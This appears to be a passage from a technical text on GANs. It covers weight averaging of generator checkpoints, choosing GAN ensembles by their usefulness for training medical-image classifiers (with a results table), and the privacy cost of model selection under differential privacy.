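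### Averaging the weights

The running average of the generator's weights, introduced earlier, is another way to combine checkpoints, and it gives a single network. After each update, the averaged weights $\phi$ move slightly toward the current weights $\theta$:

$$\phi\leftarrow\beta\phi+(1-\beta)\theta.$$

The average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ updates. In the Dirac-GAN with steps of 0.1, where one oscillation takes about 126 updates, averaging with $\beta=0.999$ reduces the generator's oscillation to 2% of its original size, while $\beta=0.9$, which covers only about ten updates, leaves 90% of it. The average therefore needs to span at least a few full oscillations, but if it is too long, it includes weights from when the generator was much worse.

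Averaging the weights of checkpoints and mixing their outputs fix different problems. Suppose a generator's samples swing between 0.2 to the left of the data and 0.2 to the right. Averaging the weights gives a generator that matches the data, while mixing outputs from the two extremes leaves every sample 0.2 away. If a generator instead alternates between drawing only sixes and drawing only eights, a mixture of its checkpoints draws both, but a generator with the averaged weights may not.

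Weight averaging works within one run, but averaging the weights of runs with different seeds is normally useless because they usually store similar features in different places in the network. Only the outputs of such runs can be combined. The averaged generator should be the one scored, since it is the one people will use. Its scores should also fluctuate less between checkpoints, so choosing the best checkpoint should bring less improvement.

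### Choosing by usefulness

If the samples will be used for a task, the most direct check is how well they work for it. In *Beyond a Single Mode*, Tronchin, Löfstedt and colleagues (2025) used GANs to make medical images for training a classifier. They trained 22 kinds of GAN on each of three data sets and saved each one at five points, which gave 110 candidates per data set. They then trained a classifier only on synthetic images and tested it on real ones. The score in the table combines the accuracy on the two classes, and 1 is perfect.

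| Classifier's training images | Chest X-rays, pneumonia | Breast ultrasound, cancer | Chest X-rays, severity of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.607 |
| One GAN, average of all 110 | 0.652 | 0.407 | 0.339 |
| One GAN, the best on the test images | 0.854 | 0.707 | 0.588 |
| All 110 GANs mixed | 0.823 | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| Random ensemble of 30 to 38 | 0.822 | 0.664 | 0.533 |
| Selected ensemble of 30 to 38 | 0.867 | 0.755 | 0.573 |

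The selected ensembles produce images close to the real training images, and their members overlap little with one another. They did far better than the average GAN, and the researchers chose them without using the test images. The best single GAN was picked using the test images, so its score is too good by an unknown amount. That makes the ensembles' lead over it on two data sets more convincing, though scores varied by 0.01 to 0.04 when the classifier was retrained. Tronchin and colleagues found no training length that was consistently best.

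Much smaller ensembles can score nearly as well. When the researchers limited the pool to six randomly chosen kinds of GAN, the ensemble selected for pneumonia had 9 members and scored 0.860.

The GAN whose images are most useful for training a classifier can have low general quality scores. For pneumonia, the most useful single GAN had a density of 0.23 and a coverage of 0.29, compared with 0.72 and 0.46 for the average GAN, so choosing by either score would probably have rejected it. Usefulness also depends on the task and should be compared with a baseline. On the other two data sets, real images alone trained a better classifier than any of the GAN images in the table.

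Choosing a model can also weaken privacy. Beaulieu-Jones, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing*, trained a GAN on data from 6,000 participants in a blood-pressure trial so that researchers could share synthetic patients instead of real records. They used differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what is released. The limit is a number, ε, and lower values are stricter. They combined samples from several epochs, and each epoch they chose added 0.05 to ε because they had to use the real data again to choose it. Training contributed 3.5 to ε and selection 0.5, for a total of 4.
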